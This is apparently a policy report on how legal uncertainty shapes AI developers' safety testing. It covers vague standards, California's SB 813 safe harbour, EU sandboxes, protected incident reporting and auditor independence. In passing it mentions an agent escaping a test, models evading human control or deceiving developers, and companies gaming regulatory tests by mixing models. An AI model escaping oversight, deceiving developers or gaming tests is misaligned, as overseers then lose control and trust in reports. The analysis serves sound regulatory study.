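In an invented example, each week of testing costs an experienced developer $1 million and a newcomer $4 million. Each developer's expected harm, in millions of dollars, is 36 divided by the number of weeks it tests. The total cost of testing and harm is lowest, at $36 million, when the experienced developer tests for six weeks and the newcomer for three. If a developer must pay for all the harm whenever it tests for less than four weeks, both test for exactly four, and the total is $38 million. If they instead think a court could require anything from two to six weeks, with each length equally likely, the experienced developer tests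 for six weeks, because that rules out liability and its testing is cheap. The newcomer tests for about 3.7 weeks. The total falls to about $36.5 million without the regulator having to find out what testing costs either company.

Companies also guess what is reasonable partly from their own circumstances. A developer that can test cheaply may assume that others can too, and so expect courts to require a lot of testing. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that this again leads the companies that can prevent harm most cheaply to do the most to prevent it.

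The benefit depends on companies having different costs, and it could disappear if the law were so vague that everyone became lax. In Raskolnikov's simulations, clearer law generally led companies to take positions that were more likely to be lawful. He measured compliance rather than the benefit to society, so both arguments can be right.

Vague standards can also be harder to game. A company that knows the exact questions in a safety test can train its model to answer them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regulator that sees only test results can't enforce some clear requirements perfectly, whatever fees and rewards it sets. Suppose a medical model must be right more than 75% of the time for men and also for women. A company has one model that is right 100% of the time for men and 60% for women, and another with the figures reversed.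 Neither passes, but if the company picks one at random for each patient, it scores 80% for both sexes and passes without improving either model. The regulator can't tell this mixture from a single model that is right 80% of the time for everyone, so it can't exclude one without excluding the other. Long checklists are especially prone to this problem.

A regulator can get some of the benefit of vagueness without leaving companies unsure of their duties. It could name the hazards that developers must test for but keep the test questions secret. That would stop companies from training on them, though not from mixing models.

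### Guidance and codes

Official guidance can reduce doubt about what a duty means, but not about whether the law will survive the next election. It should help companies that want to comply but are wasting money on guesses, and take away an excuse from companies that don't want to comply. It works poorly if courts can ignore it, or if companies treat its minimum as all they need to do.

A presumption of compliance gives companies more certainty. In the EU, companies get this presumption by following harmonised standards, but not by following the Code of Practice. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission has not yet adopted the detailed standards that companies need to apply the AI Act.

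They also warn against settling the details too soon. Nobody yet knows how to turn many of the Act's general requirements into technical tests, so developers, auditors and officials have to try things and argue about the results. If officials settle on tests before then, everyone may stop learning. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how long the uncertainty should last. It is most persuasive for hazards that researchers are only beginning to understand, and least persuasive for matters such as the format of an incident report.

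### How California's safe harbour shrank

A safe harbour can also reduce doubt about what will happen in court. California's SB 813 originally proposed a very generous one. Under the March 2025 version, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. Anyone sued over an injury caused by a certified model would have had a complete defence, unless the misconduct was intentional.

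The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have sued that company or the developer. The committee expected developers to do just enough to get a certificate, and certifiers to lower their standards to win customers. It also thought the bill would give companies a new reason not to look for dangers, since a company that knew about a problem would find it harder to deny that it had caused harm intentionally.

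The bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption of due care that victims could rebut. This would have given developers a much stronger incentive to fix flaws in certified models. Suppose a developer finds a flaw that would do $5 million of harm on average and would cost $2 million to fix. With a complete defence, the fix would save the developer nothing in court. If victims could overcome the presumption half the time, the fix would save $2.5 million, more than it costs.

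The weaker version stalled in May 2025, according to Plural Policy. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that by January 2026 the bill was mainly about a new state commission on AI standards. Legislators later dropped the commission too, and the governor signed the remaining bill in September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how to approve expert auditors, but it doesn't require companies to hire them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

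The final law may therefore give developers little extra certainty. California's trial lawyers had told the Senate committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards.

### Who writes the safe harbour, and when does it expire?

One objection to safe harbours is that a developer protected for running today's tests has less reason to invent better ones. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the protection expire. Under the original SB 813, certifiers would have had to reapply after three years, and the final law requires officials to review their criteria regularly. But every revision brings back some uncertainty, and companies that have passed the old tests have a reason to lobby against harder ones.

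Another objection is that the industry helps write the standards that protect it. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, also told legislators that it was one of the few organisations qualified to certify models under the bill's original version.

Companies would be hard to leave out because they have much of the knowledge. Trade groups opposed the early version partly because it gave them too small a role. A reasonable compromise is for companies to advise on which tests work, while officials decide what counts as a pass. Protection should cover only the hazards that the tests measure, and a company that hid bad results should lose that protection.

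### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it widely. The AI Act requires every EU country to have one. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's advice in good faith won't face fines under the Act, but it remains liable to anyone it injures.

A sandbox reduces doubt about how a particular regulator will read the law. Such doubt seems to be one reason companies delay products in Europe. A sandbox also lets officials see how their requirements work in practice. It could fail if officials become too attached to the companies they advise, or if nobody passes on what the officials learn. National authorities will run most of the EU's sandboxes, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so the sandboxes may teach officials more about products such as hospital software than about frontier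 AI.

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that British start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox. This suggests investors value the certainty sandboxes offer, but it is not evidence about safety.

### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight misunderstood their clearance to approach an airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

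Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

The reports show that people will describe their own mistakes if they don't expect punishment. The number of lives this has saved is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

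A similar system for AI would reduce doubt about enforcement and could encourage companies to report near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test but does no damage. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity, especially if the report has enough detail to help other engineers. The protection would therefore have to come mainly from the waiver. It should apply only to prompt reports of unintentional breaches, and victims should still be able to sue using other evidence. Members of the public in California can also report incidents, according to the Governor of California (2025), so a company takes a risk by staying silent.

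### Making companies look for dangers

Protected reporting helps only with problems a company has noticed. A duty to investigate would make it harder for companies to avoid noticing problems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain size for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Such a law could still be a good idea even though it would also burden Anthropic's competitors, many of which do less testing.

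Under a duty like this, a developer would no longer have to guess whether a court would expect it to look for a particular hazard. The developer could still choose an easy test, and the list of hazards would need regular updates.

Courts could award extra damages against a company that skipped a required investigation, so that skipping it would no longer save money. Extra damages work badly when the duty is unclear. Doubling the penalty for "unreasonable" conduct would frighten careful companies, because they might still lose in court. They would have much less to fear from a doubled penalty for skipping a specific test, which they could avoid by running the test.

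Gabriel Weil has proposed another use of extra damages, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disaster. Suppose a type of failure causes 1,000 accidents costing $1 million each for every disaster costing $100 billion, which is more than the company could pay. If courts added $100 million to the damages for each smaller accident, the company would pay for the risk of disaster before one happened. But nobody knows the true ratio of accidents to disasters. The extra damages would also give companies a strong reason to hide smaller accidents, the behavior protected reporting is meant to prevent.

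### Auditors whom the company doesn't choose

Outside auditors can check whether a company investigated properly. According to the Assembly committee, auditors in Illinois will be able to see any material they reasonably need. They will have to describe where a developer departed from the law, how they reached their conclusions and how they handled conflicts of interest. A draft federal bill would go further by having licensed organisations audit developers twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could refer cases to the attorney general.

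There may not be enough good auditors. Trade groups told California's legislature that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". They were opposing a bill on AI auditors, but AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) also warns of a shortage. It adds that too much focus on procedure could lead to "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer.

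Auditors also need money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a METR inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI paid for. SB 813 will let approved auditors take money from the companies they assess, but not if the payment depends on the result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again may still prefer not to upset a client.

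Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which officials assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

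Anthropic's proposals include government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would copy part of this arrangement. But while an official can recheck a chimney's emissions with a second instrument, there isn't yet an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.

### Smaller penalties for smaller breaches

If penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the breach, a company that slightly misjudges the legal limit faces only a small penalty, though the limit itself is no clearer. In the economic models, this removes the incentive to overcomply and can leave companies too lax.

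These penalties suit duties where officials can measure the shortfall, such as a promised number of days of testing. They work poorly when a developer leaves a single worrying result out of its report, because an omission that may look minor could hide the only sign that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### If AI does the compliance work

AI could make most of these remedies cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to run safety tests, monitor for incidents, write transparency reports and answer regulators' questions. But AI can't shorten a six-month waiting period, for example, and some tests need people.

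O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, but both like the idea of laws that take effect only once compliance is cheap. Their example is a law requiring permission to export models that would help amateurs engineer a pathogen. It would take effect once officials found an automated test that could identify the models the law covered, cost no more than $10,000 per model and had error rates of at most 1%. Companies would then know whether the law applied to them. But models might become dangerous before anyone had built the test, and the law would then come too late. O'Keefe and Frazier also note that a malicious developer could use the test to train a model to be better at designing pathogens.

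They also suggest that regulators could presume a company has obeyed the law if it used approved compliance tools, unless it gave those tools false or incomplete information.

When compliance is cheap, unnecessary tests waste little money, but the main limit on empty paperwork also disappears. If a file of reports is worth $200,000 to a company in court but costs $300,000 to prepare, the company won't prepare it. If AI can write it for $5,000, every company will have one, and the file will no longer show who was careful. Officials could use AI to read the files, but it would be better to ask for something harder to fake, such as access to the model so they can repeat the tests.

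### Which remedy for which problem?

Routine harms, such as leaks of customers' records, happen often enough to justify the effort of writing clear rules. Officials also know roughly what good practice looks like, so a safe harbour for companies that follow it is unlikely to protect dangerous conduct. Nobody can yet list sufficient precautions against poorly understood dangers, such as models that evade human control. A safe harbour there could protect companies that take the wrong precautions, so it makes more sense to require companies to investigate these dangers and let outsiders check the results.

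| Problem | Remedy | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine harms | Clear rules, with a safe harbour for following them | Evidence from medicine that more demanding standards improved weaker care; theory for the safe harbour |
| Companies hide near misses | Protected reporting | Long experience in aviation, but no good measure of lives saved |
| Companies avoid looking for poorly understood dangers | Duties to investigate, with extra damages for skipping them | Theory |
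| Auditors want to please their clients | Random assignment, central payment and rechecks | A randomised experiment on factory pollution |
| Nobody knows how to apply a requirement to a new product | Sandboxes and provisional guidance | Theory, plus evidence that sandboxes attract investment |
| Companies fear penalties for small misjudgements | Penalties that grow with the breach | Theory |

None of this evidence comes from frontier AI developers. The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence because it measured pollution as well as examining the auditors' reports.

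These remedies could change what the company with the flaw-finding model does before release. If the law required two weeks of attacks on the model by specialists the company didn't choose, the company would have little reason to pay a second firm to repeat the same tests. A duty to follow up specific warning signs would still require it to investigate the third gap its engineers suspect.
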